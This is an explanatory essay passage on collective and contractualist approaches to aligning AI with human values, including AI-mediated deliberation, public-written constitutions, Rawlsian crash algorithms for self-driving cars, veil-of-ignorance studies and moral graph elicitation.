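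In a comparison group, 372 people read and rated one another's opinions without seeing any group statement, and their agreement didn't grow, so mediation did more than exposure to other views. But the people in this group didn't talk to each other either, so the comparison doesn't test whether the machine works better than a conversation. The effect also may not depend on the AI, because views converged in a similar way when a human mediator's statement won.

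The machine's statements reflected minority opinions as well as the majority's. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average. By the researchers' measure, their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. This compares well with averaging preference vectors, where a minority's influence shrinks as its disagreement grows. Still, people moved towards the majority's side more often than towards the minority's.

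The obvious objection is that the machine is much like a survey with an extra round, since it collects statements and counts rankings. Participants can criticise a draft, but they can't question the people who disagree with them. Habermas holds that one well-founded objection is enough to defeat a norm, whereas the machine gives such an objection more space in the paragraph it writes. BLOG@CACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should support the human and relational side of democratic participation. Tessler and colleagues accept that their method loses body language and the chance to build relationships. But because people write in private, a loud voice can't drown out the others, and nobody has to disagree with a neighbour face to face.

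A bigger problem is that the machine doesn't check facts. When 200 people chosen to represent the British population used it in a virtual citizens' assembly, they had no expert testimony. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, while views on Brexit didn't change. With the machine, Dora, Emil and Farah would have learned about the airbags only if one of them already knew.

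People may also endorse a statement because it describes their disagreement fairly. Such a statement is useful in politics, but a car can't act on a description of a disagreement. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, notes that researchers have speculated a great deal about AI mediation systems but tested them relatively little.

### Writing a chatbot's rules

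*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes a project in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, let about 1,000 members of the American public write principles for a language model. The project built on constitutional AI, Anthropic's training method. Participants proposed rules for how an AI should behave and voted on one another's proposals. The researchers used the votes to select rules, grouped and rewrote them by hand as a public constitution, and trained a model on it.

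*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) reports that the resulting model performed at least as well as one trained on Anthropic's own constitution, and describes this as a step towards more democratic alignment. Written principles also give the public something to read and argue about, unlike the clicks of paid raters. But a model could score well overall while ignoring one of its principles, and *C3AI* (2025) points out that nobody had yet investigated how far a model trained in this way follows any particular principle.

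The project was also less deliberative than it sounds. Participants voted on proposals but couldn't reply to them, so nobody had to answer an objection. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* adds that principles chosen by most participants would govern everyone else. After the votes, four researchers turned the public's statements into principles for the training. Even if they did this carefully, they were deciding what the public had said whenever they merged two similar rules into one.

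Public input has since had some influence on the documents that companies use to guide their models' behaviour. Anthropic added a principle from this research, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for Claude 3, which it released in 2024. In 2025 OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave and compared their answers with its Model Spec, the document that sets out the behaviour it wants. It changed some of the passages that respondents disagreed with and left others alone. In both cases the company decided which of the public's suggestions to accept.

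## Building agreement and shared norms into machines

A town can discuss crash policy, but it can't discuss every case in advance, and there is no time to consult people when a crate falls off a lorry in front of a car. Some researchers therefore want machines to work out what the people affected would agree to, or to follow norms those people share, without adding up everyone's preferences.

Much of this work draws on contractualism, the view that an act is right if it follows principles that everyone affected could accept under fair conditions. Rawls's veil of ignorance is one way to make the conditions fair, because nobody behind it can favour themselves.

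### A car that protects the worst-off person

The philosopher Derek Leben turned the veil of ignorance into an algorithm in *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles*, published in 2017. The car estimates each person's chance of survival on each path, then takes the path where the lowest chance is highest. This is called the maximin rule because it maximises the minimum. Leben uses only this rule, whereas the risk planner by Geisslinger and colleagues combines a similar principle with three others.

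Suppose that a crash endangers four people and the car has two paths:

| | First person's chance of survival | Chance for each of the other three | Lowest chance | Average number of survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path A | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 2.9 |
| Path B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.7 |

Leben's car takes path B, because nobody's chance there is below 0.4. On average, this costs 1.2 more lives than path A.

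This calculation uses no survey answers. Leben (2019), in *Ethics for Robots*, argues that morality developed to solve the problem of cooperation between self-interested creatures, and that some solutions are objectively better than others, just as some bridges are better than others. Like Kim, Donaldson and Hooker, he objects that a machine that learned from people would also learn their biases. But engineers still have to decide who counts as a party to the bargain and what each party stands to lose. If they count only deaths, for instance, the calculation will leave out injuries as serious as a broken spine.

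Small errors in the estimates can also reverse the car's choice. The blog post *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017) describes a car that can hit four pedestrians, leaving each a 0.05 chance of survival, or hit a wall, leaving its passenger a 0.01 chance. Everyone it avoids has a 0.99 chance. Leben's car hits the pedestrians, although about 1.2 people would survive on average, compared with about 4 if it hit the wall. If the 0.05 and the 0.01 were swapped, the car would hit the wall. Whether four people or one will almost certainly die therefore depends on a difference of four percentage points, which is probably smaller than the error in any such estimate.

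Ties cause another difficulty. If two paths have the same lowest chance of survival, the car sets that figure aside and compares the next-lowest. Suppose one path is certain to kill one person and spare three others, and the other path is certain to do the reverse. The lowest chance is 0 on both. If the car sets aside one person on each path, the next-lowest chance is 1 on the first path and 0 on the second, so it saves the three. If it sets aside every 0 at once, as the blog post seems to describe, only 1s are left on both paths and the car chooses at random. A programmer could easily treat the choice between these two methods as a technical detail.

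Leben replies to several objections. One is that the rule gives people a reason not to protect themselves, because the car avoids whoever is most likely to die. He thinks this incentive is weak, since such crashes are rare and precautions help in all other crashes. Another is that survival chances leave out how many years people have left to live. Leben says engineers could include this information, though people might then have to carry devices that reported it to passing cars. Others find it absurd to let more people die, and he replies that any moral rule will have counterintuitive results if a machine follows it consistently.

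### What a self-interested person would choose

That last reply would be enough if people behind the veil would choose maximin. But suppose you are equally likely to be any of the four people in the table. Path A gives you a 72.5% chance of survival (2.9 out of 4), and path B gives you 42.5%. If you care only about surviving, you should choose A.

The economist John Harsanyi made this kind of argument against Rawls and concluded that people behind the veil would maximise average utility. Rawls's answer depends partly on a thicker veil, behind which people don't know the odds of ending up in each position. That answer is less convincing for cars, because Leben's algorithm needs probabilities to work.

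Keeling, who defended trolley cases as a tool for ethicists, rejects Leben's algorithm. He points out that Rawls's bargainers divide primary goods, which are things that people want whatever else they want. Survival is a primary good, but Leben's bargainers are choosing between gambles, and it isn't obvious that a probability of survival is a primary good too.

Keeling also draws on the Archimedean property, an assumption about rational gambling. Suppose someone prefers a newspaper to no newspaper, and no newspaper to death. Under this assumption, if the chance of death is small enough, she should prefer a gamble between the newspaper and death to having no newspaper. People accept this gamble whenever they cross the road to a shop. A strict maximin chooser would stay at home, because the worst possible result of crossing is death. This makes it hard to argue that rational self-interest requires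 maximin. *Original Position Models, Trade-offs and Continuity* (Daskal, 2015) traces the dispute between Harsanyi and Rawls to a closely related assumption, continuity.

The timing of the bargaining also matters. If a fleet faced the first table's crash 1,000 times, path A would kill about 1,100 people and path B about 2,300. Before anyone knows who will be in which crash, everyone faces the same risk, and it is lower under A. So even a bargainer who cared only about the worst-off person would choose A as a *policy*. But if the same kind of road user, such as a cyclist, usually has the 0.2 chance, that group could reasonably reject A, and Leben's rule would protect it.

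Other contractualists have used the same two assumptions, self-interest and ignorance of one's position, to derive a rule that minimises total harm. *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars* objects that such a rule does not distinguish between people already involved in a crash and bystanders whom the car would have to bring into it. The fourth part of Germany's rule 9 protects those bystanders. Leben's rule does not make this distinction either, because it considers only survival chances.

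It is also unclear whether Rawls's theory applies to cars at all. He meant his principles for the basic institutions of a society, and *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* notes that scholars disagree about whether those institutions include private companies.

### Putting people behind the veil

Psychologists can ask people to imagine being behind the veil of ignorance and see what they choose. Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019), in *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*, tried this with a classic dilemma, a medical case, a real donation to charity, and a law for self-driving cars. In the car case, participants imagined that they were equally likely to be any of ten people. They had a 1 in 10 chance of dying if the law made the car swerve, and a 9 in 10 chance if it made the car stay on course.

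Participants who had done this exercise made more utilitarian choices in all four cases. Huang and colleagues ruled out some other explanations, such as the exercise simply making people think about probabilities. Greene, Huang and Bazerman, in *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good*, take the findings as further support for consequentialism, the view that only outcomes matter.

But the exercise itself favoured that answer. *Moral Decision Making* objects that participants had to respond "from a purely self-interested perspective" and knew that their odds were even. A selfish person with those odds will choose the law that kills fewer people, as Harsanyi would predict.

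Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) got a more Rawlsian result in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*. They recruited 2,508 people for five online studies. Each participant belonged to a group of four that harvested trees for a bonus, and some fields had many more trees than others. An AI assistant could either help the most disadvantaged players or collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping players who already had good fields. Participants chose which principle the assistant would follow, either before or after learning which field was theirs.

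In four of the studies, people behind the veil were more likely to choose help for the worst-off. In the second study, of 890 participants, the veil multiplied the odds of this choice by 2.6. For example, if half of the informed participants had made this choice, about 72% of those behind the veil would have made it.

Weidinger and colleagues then gave participants a new field and asked what they would choose in another, hypothetical round. Some who had chosen to help the worst-off would now do better if the group maximised the harvest. Among them, 66% of those who had first chosen behind the veil kept to their choice, compared with 30% of those who had known their position. Among participants who had chosen to maximise the harvest but would now do better under the other principle, only 29% of the veil group and 33% of those who had known their position kept to their choice.

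In the first study, whether people mentioned fairness when explaining their choice accounted for about 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, while their attitude to risk accounted for only 6.5%. So they don't seem to have been merely protecting themselves in case they got a bad field, which is some evidence for Rawls's view over Harsanyi's.

The two teams' results are compatible. In the car case, somebody dies under either law, so concern for the worst-off gives little guidance. In the harvest, some players start with less and the assistant can help them. The veil makes people more impartial, but the principle they choose depends on what is at stake and what they know.

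It also depends on the options and how researchers describe them. When Weidinger and colleagues labelled the principles "Principle A" and "Principle B" and showed only bar charts, they found no significant effect. This was also another forced choice, between just two principles. Weidinger and colleagues suggest offering more, such as equal help for everyone, or a guaranteed minimum for the worst-off with maximisation above it.

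Both experiments still collect individual judgements, but from behind the veil of ignorance. If 70% of people chose one principle and 30% the other, somebody would still have to decide whether the majority should prevail. Neither study tested a decision that governs real cars. In the harvest experiment, the bonus was at most £1.50, and the other three "people" in each group were computer programs.

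### Simulating a negotiation

Leben's car uses one rule for every crash. People are more flexible, since they follow a rule in ordinary cases and think about what others would accept when the rule seems not to fit. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, want machines to do the same. Ideally, everyone affected would negotiate with full information and unlimited time. Since that is rarely possible, a machine should choose among cheaper approximations:

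| What is to be settled | People negotiate | The machine simulates a negotiation | The machine reuses an earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single case | Those affected talk it over | It predicts what they would agree to | It follows the closest precedent |
| How much each person's welfare counts | A health authority negotiates the weights | It infers what weights an action would seem to give people | It applies stored weights |
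| A rule | A legislature passes one | It imagines everyone following the rule | It follows a stored rule |

The methods generally become cheaper and less accurate towards the bottom right. To define the ideal agreement that they approximate, Levine and colleagues suggest using the Nash product:

mutual benefit of x = Δu₁(x) × Δu₂(x) × … × Δuₙ(x)

Here Δu is how much each person gains from arrangement x compared with having no agreement. Suppose that a town is choosing a speed for driverless cars on a residential street, with these invented gains:

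| Speed | Passengers gain | Residents gain | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 9 | 1 | 10 | 9 |
| 30 km/h | 4 | 5 | 9 | 20 |

Adding the gains favours 50 km/h, but multiplying them favours 30 km/h, because a product falls sharply when one party gains very little. Multiplication also doesn't require a common scale for how strongly different people feel, the lack of which troubled social choice theorists. If we measured the residents' gains in units a tenth of the size, the products would be 90 for 50 km/h and 200 for 30 km/h, so multiplying would still favour 30 km/h. The sums would be 19 and 54, so adding would now favour 30 km/h as well.

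The machine then subtracts the effort each method takes from the mutual benefit it expects the method to achieve. Suppose looking up a rule takes 1 unit of effort and simulating a negotiation takes 5. If the rule gives 50 km/h and a simulation would give 30, the machine should simulate, because 20 − 5 = 15 is more than 9 − 1 = 8. If the rule already gives 30, the machine should follow it, because 20 − 1 = 19 is more than 15. But this step brings back the problem of scale, because subtracting 5 matters less if the benefits are 90 and 200 instead of 9 and 20.

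The formula also assumes that everyone gains. In an unavoidable crash, the person the car hits gains nothing, so the formula can't be used to choose a victim. It can be used to compare policies that people might adopt beforehand, such as speed limits, under which everyone can expect to be safer.

Levine and colleagues tested the idea on language models, using 240 cases that an AI agent might face. In one type of case, the agent must decide whether to open a protected file on a shared drive when the colleague who owns it can't be reached. Half the cases were easy because the parties would agree to follow the usual rule. In the hard half, everyone would benefit from breaking the rule.

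Models prompted to follow rules did well on the easy cases and much worse on the hard ones. Those prompted to simulate a negotiation gave nearly perfect answers but used the most text. Models that first chose between the two methods usually followed rules in easy cases and simulated a negotiation in hard ones, which kept accuracy high with a moderate amount of text.

This shows that a prompt can get a model to vary its effort sensibly, but not that the model can predict what people would agree to. The researchers wrote the cases and decided the correct answers themselves, and nobody asked owners of protected files whether they would have consented. The formula still relies on individual judgements, in the form of gains that the machine has to guess. The machine also has to decide whom a choice affects, and anyone it overlooks is left out of the simulated negotiation.

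In one of the team's examples, a road sign reads "emergency vehicles only". The rule's purpose suggests that an ordinary car carrying medical staff to an emergency may enter, and that an ambulance whose driver is visiting a friend may not. A self-driving car that took this purpose into account would follow the sign better than one that applied it literally. But pedestrians rely on cars to obey signs. If every car could make an exception whenever it judged that the people affected would agree, pedestrians would find it harder to know when to cross. A fleet therefore needs stricter limits on reinterpreting signs than an individual driver does.

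### A road user with duties

A contractualist car still has to estimate what individuals want or how much they would gain. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) question whether AI should be aligned with preferences. They argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and that these preferences change with context. They would instead align each AI system with standards for its social role, such as those of a good assistant, and have everyone with a stake in the system negotiate those standards.

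When a rater picks the better of two chatbot answers, developers usually treat the choice as the rater's own preference. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), which builds on this work, instead describes it as a judgement about whether an answer is good *of its kind*. For example, a rater who hates small talk can still see that a friendly greeting suits a customer service bot.

The obvious role for a self-driving car is that of a road user, with duties such as driving slowly enough to stop within the distance it can see, leaving cyclists room, giving way at crossings, and stopping after a crash. Most of these duties apply long before anyone is in danger. The role also resolves some questions that surveys left open. Good drivers brake for a pedestrian whether or not that person is an executive, so wealth has no place in the role. Drivers also don't normally mount the pavement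 to escape a hazard, because people there are entitled to expect no cars.

The role is less helpful in the case of Ruth, the cyclist and the oncoming driver. A road user owes care to both the cyclist and the driver, and the usual duties don't settle how to divide a risk between them. Luhmann would have expected this, since he thought shared values stop guiding people when those values conflict. Engineers would still need something like risk-based planning for these cases, though the duties would rule out some paths first.

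People can also disagree about what the role is. Ruth might see her car as a chauffeur, who puts the passenger first. A manufacturer has a commercial reason to agree with her, while the cyclist would insist that the car is a road user like any other. Existing norms may also be unfair, because drivers have had more influence over them than children or wheelchair users. A car that watches in every direction and never gets tired could reasonably have stricter duties than a human driver.

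Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people concerned to settle such questions by agreement. They would still need to find out what individuals think, but would ask "What may we expect of a car on this street?" instead of "Whom would you rather it hit?" Their paper outlines a broad research programme with deliberately brief arguments, so it doesn't report a negotiation over any actual role. Until somebody holds one, we won't know whether cyclists and car owners would agree on much beyond the existing highway code.

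### From slogans to a graph of values

People may answer even a better question with a slogan. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) developed a method for finding the values behind slogans, called moral graph elicitation. Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, they treat values as criteria that people use to make choices and care about for their own sake. If you are choosing a restaurant for dinner with an old friend, you will check that it's open and look for somewhere you can talk intimately, but only the second criterion expresses a value.

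The process has five steps:

1. **Interview.** The participant picks a difficult question that someone might put to a chatbot. GPT-4 then asks what the chatbot should consider in replying. If the participant gives a slogan, GPT-4 asks what good thing it protects, or for a story about a time when the participant lived by it.
2. **Value card.** GPT-4 writes a short list of what the participant pays attention to in such choices, and the participant edits it. One card about abortion advice included looking for actions that affirm the person's autonomy.
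3. **Comparison.** The software merges duplicate cards, and GPT-4 writes stories about people who move from one value to another. Participants say whether the person in the story became wiser, meaning that the new value clarifies what mattered about the old one or balances it with something else.
4. **Graph.** If most of those asked say yes, the software draws an arrow from the old value to the wiser one. Each arrow applies only in a particular context, such as advising someone in distress.
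5. **Ranking.** PageRank, the method that Google used to rank web pages, finds the leading values for each context.

PageRank matters because it passes support along the arrows. Suppose that many people think "give her the facts" is wiser than "tell her what to do", and a few think "help her find out what she wants" is wiser still. A count of direct votes could rank "give her the facts" first. PageRank passes much of that value's support on to "help her find out what she wants".

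Klingefjord and colleagues tried the process on a sample of 500 Americans that matched the population in age, sex and political affiliation. The questions were about abortion, a child who refuses to do homework, and the weapons that rioters used at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Participants took a median of 15 minutes, and 97% completed a card. The final graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. About 89% felt the process represented them well, and 89% thought their own value was placed fairly. About 70% said they had learned something about other people's values.

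The researchers also hoped that expertise would rank highly without anyone choosing the experts. They found 60 conversations about abortion with participants who had had or considered one. The most common value in these conversations, called "Informed Autonomy", rose in the PageRank ranking as more people's comparisons came in, but fell slightly in a count of direct votes. This is encouraging, but the evidence is thin because it concerns one value that appeared in 22% of those conversations, or about 13.

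The stories are the weakest part of the method. The researchers told GPT-4 to write stories that made each change of values sound like a plausible gain in wisdom, and then asked participants whether it was one. Some participants may therefore have agreed because the writing was persuasive. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the model could bias the results and suggest using real people's stories later. The participants also never spoke to one another, so they couldn't object when others judged their values less wise.

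This method still depends on individual judgements, both in the cards and in the majority votes behind the arrows. The researchers chose the questions, and a language model worded the contexts. When they published, the researchers had not yet trained a model on the graph, so the participants had approved only of a diagram. The graph may also go out of date. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* criticises the usual training methods for relying on a fixed snapshot of people's preferences, and the graph would have the same problem unless developers kept adding to it.

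Nobody has made a moral graph for cars, but we can imagine part of one. Emil's card might begin with looking out for children, and a pensioner's with leaving time for people who cross slowly. Both people might accept a third card as wiser, one about watching for anyone who can't easily get out of the way. It covers both children and pensioners, and it gives engineers a good deal of guidance on speeds and distances.

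It doesn't settle what to do if the car must hit one of the two. Klingefjord and colleagues expect some conflicts to have no balancing value and to show up as circles in the graph, like the one formed by the rankings of Dora, Emil and Farah. They found one small circle and ignored its arrows. For such cases, they suggest giving people personalised models or using another method such as voting. Personalised models might work for chatbots, but the child and the pensioner have to cross in front of the same car, so that leaves voting.
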